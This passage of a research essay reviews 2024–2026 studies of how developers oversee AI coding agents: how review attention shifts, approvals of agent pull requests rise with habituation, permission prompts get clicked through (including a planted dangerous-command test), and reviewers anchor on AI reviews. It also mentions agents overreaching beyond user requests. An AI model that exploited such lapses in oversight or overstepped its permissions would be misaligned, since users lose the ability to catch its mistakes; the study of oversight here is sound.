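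In interviews afterwards, people's accounts matched their behaviour only loosely, with some overstating their checking and at least one understating it. Many said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the length of their jumps hadn't changed. Twenty of the 32 said they had treated all the code alike, though they still tended to glance at the prompt or the labelled passages. A test manager who trusted AI more than human programmers to get the logic right said he paid AI-written code little attention unless he had time to spare, yet his eyes spent longer on it.

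The other 12 said they looked for different things in labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to check the code's style and its consistency with the rest of the project, while those who trusted it less looked harder at the logic. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of pull request reviewers, describes a similar shift. For complicated logic, reviewers reported about as many kinds of check for AI-written changes as for human-written ones, but relied less on the author's explanation and on trust in the author.

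Looking for different things in an agent's code could make a review better or worse. A reviewer who expects sound logic and untidy style will probably find the untidy style. But the agent in the billing example made a logical mistake, so that reviewer would be checking for the wrong thing.

These reviewers were only partly working within their own expertise. They knew Python and had worked in the industry for seven years on average, but the files came from outside their own projects, so they had no unwritten project rules to draw on. The researchers also left out the tests that a real pull request would usually include. Maintainers reviewing their own code might use the extra time better, or might feel they didn't need it.

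### Experts give agents more to do

The largest body of evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its agent Claude Code, from around 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read the transcripts and rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale. The rating applied to the task rather than the person's career, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language would count as a beginner. A high rating is therefore close to a sign that the user was working in their own field.

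| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions per prompt | 5 | 12 |
| Words of agent output per prompt | 600 | 3,200 |
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success, after the session hit trouble | 4% | 15% |

Experts' prompts lead to more agent actions than novices' prompts partly because the work differs. When Anthropic compared sessions of similar type and value, from the same month and with the same family of models, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Four steps separate a novice from an expert, so an expert's prompt would lead to about 41% more actions (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), compared with 140% more in the raw figures.

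The longer chains could reflect skilled delegation as well as a lack of supervision. The billing maintainer might ask the agent to add a choice of currency, leave closed invoices alone, follow the pattern of an earlier change and run the payment tests. The agent can then take a dozen steps without further instructions. A newcomer who types "let people pay in euros" will get less done per prompt and have to explain more later. The number of actions would be the same whether the maintainer then read the finished change line by line in an editor or committed it unread.

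The division of decisions is just as ambiguous. Across all users, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to edit and what code to write. These figures measure who made each decision, not who checked it. If a developer read and agreed with every line Claude wrote, those decisions would still count as Claude's.

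The success rates don't establish how closely experts check the code either. A session counted as a verified success only if a model judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, committed code or the user saying that it worked. A faulty change can meet both conditions. If the billing maintainer committed the currency change without noticing the closed invoices, the session would probably count as a success by an expert. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what happens to the code afterwards.

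The ratings are also somewhat circular. The model rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify, and by whether users tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. People who visibly check the agent's work are therefore more likely to be rated as experts, so finding that "experts" in this data check more would prove little. Someone with deep knowledge who silently approves everything might get a lower rating, and would then be missing from the group where over-reliance by experts should appear.

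Records from open-source projects show that users often push back on coding agents. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions with these agents. Users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in half of all turns, and only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in commits. In 41% of sessions, though, agents wrote nearly all of the committed code.

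Such frequent rejection doesn't show how closely people read the code. Someone who runs the program, sees an error message and pastes it back to the agent has pushed back without opening a file. This kind of testing catches faults that visibly break a program, but it would miss the recalculated invoices, which would go unnoticed until an accountant found them.

### The missing comparison

Research in other professions suggests that experts may be hard to mislead. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier work in which experts tended to discount good advice and novices tended to follow bad advice. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, particularly when it contradicted their first diagnosis. How people respond to advice seems to depend mainly on how competent they feel, which doesn't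 always match their actual competence.

The trivia players studied by Gor and colleagues were also hard to mislead. But they and the radiologists had their own answers to compare with the AI's, while a programmer reading an agent's change often has no solution of their own to compare it with.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether AI-written assertions of varying quality were correct and complete. Assertions are statements in code about what should be true when it runs. The programmers judged them poorly and were overconfident, and explanations in plain English gave no overall benefit. The experiment did not test how programmers review changes to a system they have maintained for years.

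No published study seems to have tested the same professionals both inside and outside their own field on AI-written code with known errors. Määttä and colleagues consider even the more basic question of how professionals evaluate AI-generated code to be open. Their planned interviews should help explain why developers choose some checks over others, but interviews can't measure what share of errors developers catch.

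In a suitable experiment, researchers would recruit the maintainers of two projects and plant faults in AI-written changes to both. Every maintainer would review both sets, so each project would be familiar to half of the reviewers and unfamiliar to the other half. The faults would stay the same while the reviewers' knowledge of the code varied. The hardest part would be writing faults that depend on local knowledge, such as the rule about closed invoices, because that would require help from people who know each project but aren't among the reviewers.

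Suppose maintainers found 7 of 10 faults in their own project and 3 of 10 in the other. Knowing the code would clearly have helped, but the researchers would still need to explain why the maintainers missed three faults in their own project. They could show the maintainers the relevant lines afterwards and ask whether anything was wrong. A maintainer who recognised a fault at once had the knowledge to reject it but had let it through.

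## Does scrutiny fade as approvals accumulate?

In Huang and colleagues' study, developers reviewed every change in their own field, but each session lasted only 45 minutes. Someone who reads an agent's first pull request line by line may skim its two-hundredth. That could be habituation, in which attention to a task weakens after many uneventful repetitions, or a sensible response to the agent's good work so far. Records of real reviews show that people approve more of agents' code as they gain experience with it, but they don't show which explanation is right. The evidence for habituation is stronger for permission prompts, where developers approve an agent's actions rather than its code.

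### Reviews of agents' pull requests

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked how 400 people reviewed AI agents' pull requests over seven months of 2025. The 11,429 reviews come from AIDev, a public dataset of agent-written changes to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from other users). GitHub Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor wrote nearly all the changes, and each person had reviewed at least ten of them. The researchers put each person's reviews in chronological order, split them into tenths, and compared the first tenths with the last.

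| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented (the remainder) | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Reviewers only left comments in more than half of reviews, so the low approval rates don't mean that they rejected most changes. A pull request can go through several rounds of comments before someone approves it, and the approval rate could therefore rise just because agents' changes needed fewer rounds.

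The tenths also make the shift look bigger than it was for a typical reviewer. Approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of people's reviews to 36.8% in the second. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and 20% didn't change. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviews, found that the rise was gradual and that the average shift was small compared with the variation between reviewers. It also limited the tenths to the 173 people with at least 20 reviews each.

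Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations for the rise:

- Agents might have been submitting smaller changes, but the median size hardly moved.
- Approval might have risen for everyone as the months passed, whatever their experience. The researchers fitted a separate model for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from both the date and the number of reviews the person had already done. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them, while the date made almost no difference on average.
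- Reviewers might have become more lenient about all code. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' changes rose from 30.7% to about 39%.
- One agent might have improved a lot. But among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by 9 or 10 percentage points for each of Copilot, Codex and Devin. (It fell for Cursor, on very little data.)

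These checks vary in strength. The effect of a reviewer's experience is hard to separate from the effect of time, because later reviews also have later dates and the median reviewer did only 17. The comparison with human-written code uses monthly averages and doesn't follow the same people over time. The follow-up also describes human approval as having no clear direction rather than falling. Teams may have started giving agents the routine work and keeping the harder changes for people, which would widen the gap between the two approval rates even if reviewers' standards stayed the same. Approval would also rise by similar amounts across agents if they had all improved, and their makers did update them during 2025.

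### Earned trust, workload or habituation?

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was usually sound, which would justify their trust. They may have had too much to review and approved changes to clear the backlog. Or they may have stopped looking closely out of habit.

Reviewers did become slower to respond, with the median time from opening a pull request to its review growing from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The slowdown fits the workload explanation, but the measure includes time requests spent waiting in a queue, and longer waits had almost no correlation with approval.

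The researchers lean towards habituation, mainly because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points left 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate was stable left about as many as before. They argue that if trust were simply earned, reviewers would approve more changes but inspect them just as thoroughly.

Comments could become rarer without scrutiny fading, because people have less to say about changes they approve. Suppose a reviewer leaves no comments when approving and an average of 1.4 otherwise. If approvals rise from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, the average falls from 1.01 comments per review to 0.81, close to the observed 0.79, even if the reviewer reads just as carefully. Real reviewers comment on some of the changes they approve, so this probably doesn't explain the whole drop, but it could explain much of it. Earned trust can also justify lighter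 inspection, since under the checking rule, fewer checks are warranted as faults become rarer.

The comments that reviewers did leave were as detailed as before. In their follow-up, Yu and colleagues looked for signs of declining effort in the wording of comments and found none on their four standard measures. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last, and it was about as likely to ask for something or to point to specific code. These results suggest that reviewers were still putting thought into their comments, but a reviewer who approved most changes unread and commented properly on the rest would leave much the same record.

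An approval rate can't settle the question, because it mixes the over-reliance rate with two other things. Let q be the share of changes that are sound, u the under-reliance rate and o the over-reliance rate. The approval rate is then

q × (1 − u) + (1 − q) × o

The approval rate rises if agents' code improves (higher q), if reviewers reject good code less often (lower u), or if they approve bad code more often (higher o). The invented figures below show how each change could raise the rate from 28% to 42%. For simplicity, anything short of approval counts as a rejection.

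| | Sound changes (q) | Under-reliance rate (u) | Over-reliance rate (o) | Approval rate | Faulty changes approved, per 100 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 50% | 6% | 28% | 3 |
| Agents improve | 82% | 50% | 6% | 42% | 1 |
| Reviewers drop needless objections | 50% | 22% | 6% | 42% | 3 |
| Reviewers miss more faults | 50% | 50% | 34% | 42% | 17 |

"Earned trust" could describe either of the two middle rows, and habituation would produce the last. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities. They acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

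Other research on the quality of agents' code is mixed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which draws on the same dataset, found that developers reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human-written ones. Agents' code was also less likely overall to contain "security smells", patterns that suggest a weakness, such as a password written into the program. But approval didn't clearly rise most for the agents whose code was better. It rose by 9.1 percentage points for Copilot, whose pull requests drew the most requests for changes, and by only 1.8 for Codex, though the true Codex figure could be quite different because the sample had just 51 Codex reviewers. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed changes in 182 projects and found that agents' contributions needed more corrective work after merging than people's did, and introduced more security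 weaknesses.

None of this tests habituation directly. To do that, researchers would need to know whether the changes people approved late in their records had more faults than those they approved early.

Overall, projects seem to review agents' code more often than they used to. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that projects merged without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. This drop doesn't rule out habituation, because the figure measures only whether a review took place, not how careful it was.

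### Does a failure restore attention?

An experiment with planted faults can measure whether people catch less after a run of good work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two, it failed the automatic checks, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it passed the checks but contained a defect that participants could find only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or running their own tests.

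Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests that a failure makes people more careful, but that a single success can undo this. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and participants who had already seen a visible failure caught about the same share of silent defects overall as those who hadn't (40% against 39%).

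Feedback may have a larger effect. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Participants caught 28% of silent defects before this and 51% afterwards. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but repetition doesn't have to make people worse. Reviewers in open-source projects get much less of this feedback, because they may not learn that they approved a fault until months later, if ever.

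Most participants rated themselves as intermediate Python programmers, and the tasks were new to them rather than drawn from their own code. The seven advanced programmers caught 57% of the silent defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners, so experience probably helps. The experiment had too few experts to show whether their attention fades more slowly than that of other programmers.

### Permission prompts

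Developers who approve each of an agent's actions may see dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, and the company's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A rate this high needn't mean inattention. If 99 of every 100 prompts are for harmless commands, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of them. To measure attention, researchers have to include a command that the user should refuse.

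Anthropic ran a test through a research vendor with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it didn't run anything harmful. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured.

| | Share of dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
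| Testers, overall | 13.6% |
| Testers, early in a session | about 17% |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% |
| Anthropic's automated check | 89% |

The fall from 17% to 5% fits habituation, but it could also reflect differences between the testers. The article doesn't say how the researchers chose when the dangerous command would appear. If the testers who had already answered 50 prompts were mostly people who clicked quickly from the start, they would have done worse even without habituation.

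Even taken at face value, the decline in scrutiny within a session explains only a small part of the failure. More than four in five testers approved the command before they had seen many prompts. Some may have been used to clicking through prompts in other software, and others may not have cared much what happened.

The testers had little reason to care, because they were working in a test environment where a bad command couldn't have destroyed anything of theirs. The billing maintainer would have more to lose and would be more likely to recognise the name of a live database in a command. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and no one would be evaluating a maintainer rushing to meet a deadline. It is also unclear how many of the testers programmed for a living, since the article calls them "paid professional testers" and its chart calls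 them "paid developers". The result is strong evidence that people can overlook a dangerous command in a prompt, but the 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often experts would catch one in their own work.

Anthropic was also arguing for its product. The experiment supports a decision announced in the same article, that for most users a model will check actions by default instead of prompting for approval. Anthropic had conceded in an earlier article that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant prompts wear people out, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

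People were considerably more alert in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for. Based on Yan's figures, participants who approved each action separately let through about 40% of the seven, compared with 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. An automated reviewer let through slightly more, about 46%.

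The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but how often testers should have refused an action may matter a lot. In Yan's simulation, they should have refused more than a third of the actions, while Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones. Dangerous commands are also rare in practice, so Anthropic's experiment is more realistic in this respect.

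Practitioners describe the same fading in themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 107 others about permission prompts. About a third of those surveyed said they had become less careful with prompts over time, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were always similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". The loss of attention may be selective, since 77% of those surveyed said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

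Salerno and colleagues warn against assuming that a user's past approvals reflect what the user wants. Some proposed tools learn from past decisions to answer future prompts. If the user was tired or in a hurry when making those decisions, such a tool would learn to approve things the user never really considered.

Knowing about the dangers of agents doesn't seem to stop developers from approving their actions without looking closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often did this for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

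### More auto-approval, more interruptions

Many developers avoid some or all permission prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

People do this more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with about ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops.)

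Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to step in while the agent is working. Experienced users let it run and stop it when something goes wrong. Anthropic uses the finding to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. Such rules would also restrict its own products.

The interruption figures are weaker evidence of vigilance than they first appear. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Many interruptions are also unrelated to catching mistakes. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because users had enough help or wanted to take the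 next step themselves. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input.

A longer turn also gives the user more to interrupt. In Anthropic's later study of expertise, an expert's prompt led to 12 actions on average and a novice's to 5. If experienced and new users differ in the same way, interruptions fell from 5 per 500 actions (1%) to 9 per 1,200 (0.75%). The comparison is rough, because someone with hundreds of sessions isn't necessarily an expert in the task at hand. But it shows that people could interrupt more turns while stepping in less often per action.

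Anthropic's staff intervened less often between August and December 2025, falling from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop looks more like justified trust in Claude than carelessness, although Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

Wu and colleagues found no evidence that developers who gave agents more autonomy were more careful in other ways, as would be expected if experienced users were replacing one kind of oversight with another. These developers tended to approve actions without a close look more often, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access. They may have made up for it by watching the agent while it worked. More than half of all respondents said they did this and stepped in when needed, but the paper doesn't report whether those who gave agents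 more autonomy did it more.

Experienced users have evidently given up much of their step-by-step control, and it is unclear how far watching the agent closely makes up for this. The loss matters less when they can undo the agent's work. If the billing maintainer lets an agent edit files freely but reads all the changes before committing them, approval prompts would have added little. But if the agent runs a script that recalculates invoices in the live database, the maintainer may notice a mistake only after the invoices have changed.

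### Why people reject plans but approve prompts

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. People who approve permission prompts with little scrutiny evidently don't approve everything an agent presents.

One likely reason is that a plan gives them more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agents ask for approval and finds that plans and previews of edits are the most informative. Most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) similarly criticizes prompts for showing the command rather than its effect on the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a script may give the script's name without showing what it does. Reading such a prompt more carefully wouldn't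 help much, and users who face too many of them start allowing everything.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the line-by-line changes in an agent's code were less likely than others to approve without checking four of the riskier kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. The changes may have given them something concrete to check, or careful people may simply check both the code and the actions.

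Plans also arrive less often and at a better moment, before the agent has done the work and while the user is still thinking about what they want. If habituation comes from repetition alone, fewer requests should help even if each one contains no more information. Anthropic's figures can't separate the effect of better information from that of fewer interruptions.

Users can also reject a plan without having caught a mistake. People often turn down a workable plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds, whereas few have a preference about how an agent lists the files in a folder. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands are dangerous. Anthropic planted dangerous commands but reports no similar test with faulty plans, so the 39% figure shows that users engage with plans but doesn't measure how many faulty ones they stop.

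For the billing change, the maintainer couldn't tell from a prompt to run a script called "update_currency" whether it would affect closed invoices. If they read the line "convert existing invoices to the new currency" in a plan, they could object in seconds, using local knowledge that the agent lacks. But if the agent decided to convert the invoices only after it had started work, that step wouldn't be in the plan, and the maintainer would have to find the mistake in the code.

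## What do reviewers miss when an AI has reviewed the code first?

In many teams, an AI system now comments on a pull request before any person reads it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, and 93% had seen a review bot comment on changes they were reviewing. Such comments could help reviewers find mistakes, or lead them to check the lines the AI mentioned and neglect the rest. The main experiment on this, from 2024, used GPT-4, which is far weaker than today's models.

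### The 2024 experiment

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recruited 29 developers with an average of 11.4 years of programming experience. All but one were working professionals, and the other had been one previously. The developers reviewed six small programs, such as a to-do list manager and a tic-tac-toe game. Each program had a Java and a Python version, ranging from 75 to 528 lines. The researchers injected 48 issues across the 12 versions. Some were logic errors, but most were issues such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the code.

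The developers reviewed code under three conditions:

- Unaided, as in an ordinary review.
- Starting from a review that ChatGPT had written using GPT-4.
- Starting from a complete review, which named every injected issue. The researchers wrote it themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that it was automatic.

Most of them did one review under each condition, with a different program each time. When reviewers started from a supplied review, they could delete, edit or add comments before submitting it. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 per condition.

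| | Unaided | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the reviewer kept (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of injected issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
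| Time taken (average) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers kept an average of 89% of ChatGPT's points. (The averages in the table give 81%, probably because the 89% averages each review's own percentage.) Yet they found no more of the injected issues than unaided reviewers did. ChatGPT's reviews had already named 42% of these issues on average, so the reviewers added very little. One serious error ChatGPT missed was in code that used base 8 instead of base 16 to convert numbers to hexadecimal.

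The extra points in the AI-assisted reviews were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The injected issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's other points averaged 1.6. The raters agreed only modestly, though they rarely gave the same issue opposite scores.

The researchers recorded whether reviewers kept a comment, not whether it was correct, so the 89% isn't an over-reliance rate. Some of the kept comments may have been wrong, but many were probably true and unimportant.

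The AI reviews saved no time. Reviewers took longer on average with them, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Reviewers had to read each comment and check it against the code, even when the review was complete and correct. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that, in randomised trials at a company, reviewers who saw AI-written patches also took longer, apparently because they felt responsible for checking them. Collapsing the patches on the screen removed the delay. In everyday use, an AI reviewer may still speed things up. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, found that open-source projects dealt with people's pull requests faster after adopting GitHub's Copilot reviewer, though pull requests from bots took longer.

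### Anchoring, or the same easy issues?

Tufano and colleagues think the AI review biased the people who started from it. The AI's comments could have anchored their attention. A reviewer who finds nine comments, each attached to particular lines, might judge those first and soon have a respectable review. They might then search the rest of the code late, if at all, and with the AI's examples shaping their idea of what a problem looks like. The absence of comments elsewhere may also reassure them. A developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that reviewers would think "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it."

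The best evidence of what reviewers miss after an AI review is where they commented. Individual reviews covered about as many lines with AI as without, but the AI-assisted ones overlapped more, so together they covered 371 distinct lines instead of 484. In one program, three unaided reviewers reported eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented, while three who started from ChatGPT's review reported only three such issues. A second reviewer therefore adds less if both start from the same AI review.

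Comments don't fully show what reviewers paid attention to, because a reviewer may study a passage and have nothing to say about it. Eye tracking would help, but Khojah and colleagues used it to test the effect of labelling code as AI-written, not the effect of an AI review.

Overlap between the issues ChatGPT found and those reviewers would have found anyway could also explain the result. If ChatGPT named only the easy issues, reviewers could search as hard as ever and still finish with 50%. If ChatGPT's finds and the reviewers' finds had been unrelated, reviewers should have caught half of the 58% that ChatGPT missed, for a total of 71%. The shortfall could come from anchoring, overlap, or both.

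A later comparison suggests that the overlap between human and AI reviews may be small. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) compared 447 suggestions that human reviewers had made on 179 pull requests with GPT-4 Turbo's reviews of the same files. The model made the same suggestion in 10% of cases, or 23% counting partial matches. It also made many suggestions that the human reviewers hadn't, and about 40% of the 292 that the researchers examined were meaningful. One identified a real bug, in which code meant to shorten a list of failed web domains overwrote the list of renewed ones.

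If people and AI notice such different things, ChatGPT probably named some things Tufano's reviewers would have missed. But the comparison is loose. Most of the human suggestions in Crupi and colleagues' sample were about tidying or restructuring code, and many depended on knowing the project, whereas the issues in the 2024 experiment did not. The 10% also isn't a bug detection rate.

An earlier experiment, however, suggests that existing comments don't always narrow a reviewer's search. In *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), 85 developers reviewed code that in some cases already carried a comment about a bug. A comment about an unusual type of bug made them more likely to find another of that type, and no less likely to find other bugs. A list of nine comments may still have a stronger effect than one, since it takes longer to check and looks more like a finished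 review.

The 2024 experiment is also too small to be conclusive. Starting from ChatGPT's review made almost no difference to the odds of finding an injected issue, after adjusting for the program, the type of issue and the reviewer's experience. But the standard error is large enough that the review could have roughly halved or doubled those odds. A reviewer who would find 50% of the issues unaided could therefore find anywhere from 33% to 67% with it. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge the low statistical power and ask for replications, but no direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026.

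### Experience and confidence

In the same regressions, developers with more programming experience were more confident in their reviews, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale for every ten years, but they weren't better at finding the injected issues. Ten more years of experience was associated with 16% lower odds of finding one, though the uncertainty ranges from 45% lower to 30% higher, so experience could still help modestly.

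These estimates combine all three conditions, so they don't show whether an AI review swayed veterans more or less than other developers. They show only that veterans' confidence was a poor indicator of how much they had found. Skill may also matter more than years of experience, since the advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment caught many more silent defects than the beginners did.

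A bigger problem is that none of the reviewers knew the code beforehand. Tufano and colleagues chose programs that any experienced developer could understand without special knowledge. That made the test fair, but it removed a maintainer's main advantage. The billing maintainer might check the effect on closed invoices regardless of what the AI had commented on. Or they might spend their fifteen minutes on nine comments about naming and error messages, and never get to the invoices. We can't tell from the experiment which is more likely.

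### What developers prefer on familiar code

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at the software company WirelessCar that did include reviewers who knew the code. Ten developers, four of them from the team that owned the code, each reviewed two of the company's real pull requests. For one pull request, an LLM assistant began with a summary and a list of possible problems. For the other, it responded only when the developer asked a question. The researchers designed this second version partly in response to Tufano and colleagues' findings.

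Most developers preferred the AI to go first, especially on large or unfamiliar pull requests. Some preferred to ask it questions instead when they knew the code well or wanted full control. One developer said he would let the AI do most of the work on a small, low-risk change. Another liked having the AI go first on large changes but worried about getting "a bit colored" by its suggestions and missing something else.

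These preferences are partly reassuring, because developers who hold back the AI's opinion on code they know are protecting their own judgement where it is most useful. But they want the AI to lead on large and unfamiliar changes, where they are least able to notice what it has left out. The study measured preferences and didn't count the faults people found, so it can't show whether either version led to better reviews.

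In Newman and colleagues' survey of developers, 57% said they used AI comments to understand a change or guide their attention, and 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid. Most (78%) thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% thought it had made them worse. But 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

Some of the redirected attention may be a sensible division of labour. In the same survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and interviewees said AI made this possible by dealing with small problems. This works only if the AI catches the small problems, since the person has stopped looking for them.

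People also need to keep asking the questions that AI reviewers seldom raise. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that over 95% of AI agents' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects. Human reviewers also asked why a change was necessary, discussed tests and passed on knowledge. A reviewer working down an AI's list of defects might not think to ask, for example, whether a change should affect invoices that are already closed.

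Projects adopted 16.6% of the agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of people's. Reviewers kept 89% of ChatGPT's points in 2024, but leaving a comment in a review is easier than changing the code to adopt a suggestion. Presentation also seems to matter. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* that developers were more likely to act on AI comments that were short and included code.

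### When the AI review is much better

The complete review in the 2024 experiment was meant to simulate a future tool. Reviewers kept almost everything in it and so reported nearly all the injected issues. They also added more than five points of their own on average, so they were still reading the code. But this condition couldn't reveal over-reliance. The supplied review included every injected issue and no planted errors, so trusting it completely would have produced the same score as checking it carefully.

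Real AI reviewers have improved a lot since GPT-4. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the change was merged, and people found the other half afterwards. An AI reviewer was counted as finding a bug if it named it in its top five comments. The best one, using Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for a model about five months older.

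Their figures allow a rough estimate of how many bugs reviewers would miss because of anchoring. Suppose a fully anchored reviewer reports only the bugs in the AI's top five comments, while an independent reviewer also reports every bug the original human reviewers caught.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds, of bugs that human reviewers caught | 59.1% | 79.6% |
| AI finds, of bugs that human reviewers missed | 36.4% | 64.2% |
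| Fully anchored reviewer, all bugs | 47.7% | 71.9% |
| Independent reviewer plus AI, all bugs | 68.2% | 82.1% |
| Loss from anchoring, in percentage points | 20.5 | 10.2 |

The newer model halves the loss. Unaided review scores 50% here. A person who merely repeated the older model's findings would score slightly lower, and one who repeated the newer model's would score much higher. A team that anchors on a good AI review could therefore do better than one with no AI review, while still wasting part of what its reviewers know.

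The 50% comes from how the researchers chose the bugs, so it doesn't measure how well people review. The benchmark also leaves out bugs nobody has found yet, and it doesn't count false alarms.

Agents did worse on two large private codebases, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. The rest required knowledge of the project, other files or how the program behaves when it runs. Agents also sometimes trusted a misleading description of the change. The bugs that a good AI reviewer misses are therefore more likely to be ones that a maintainer is well placed to catch, and anchoring on the AI's review would make the maintainer less likely to catch them.

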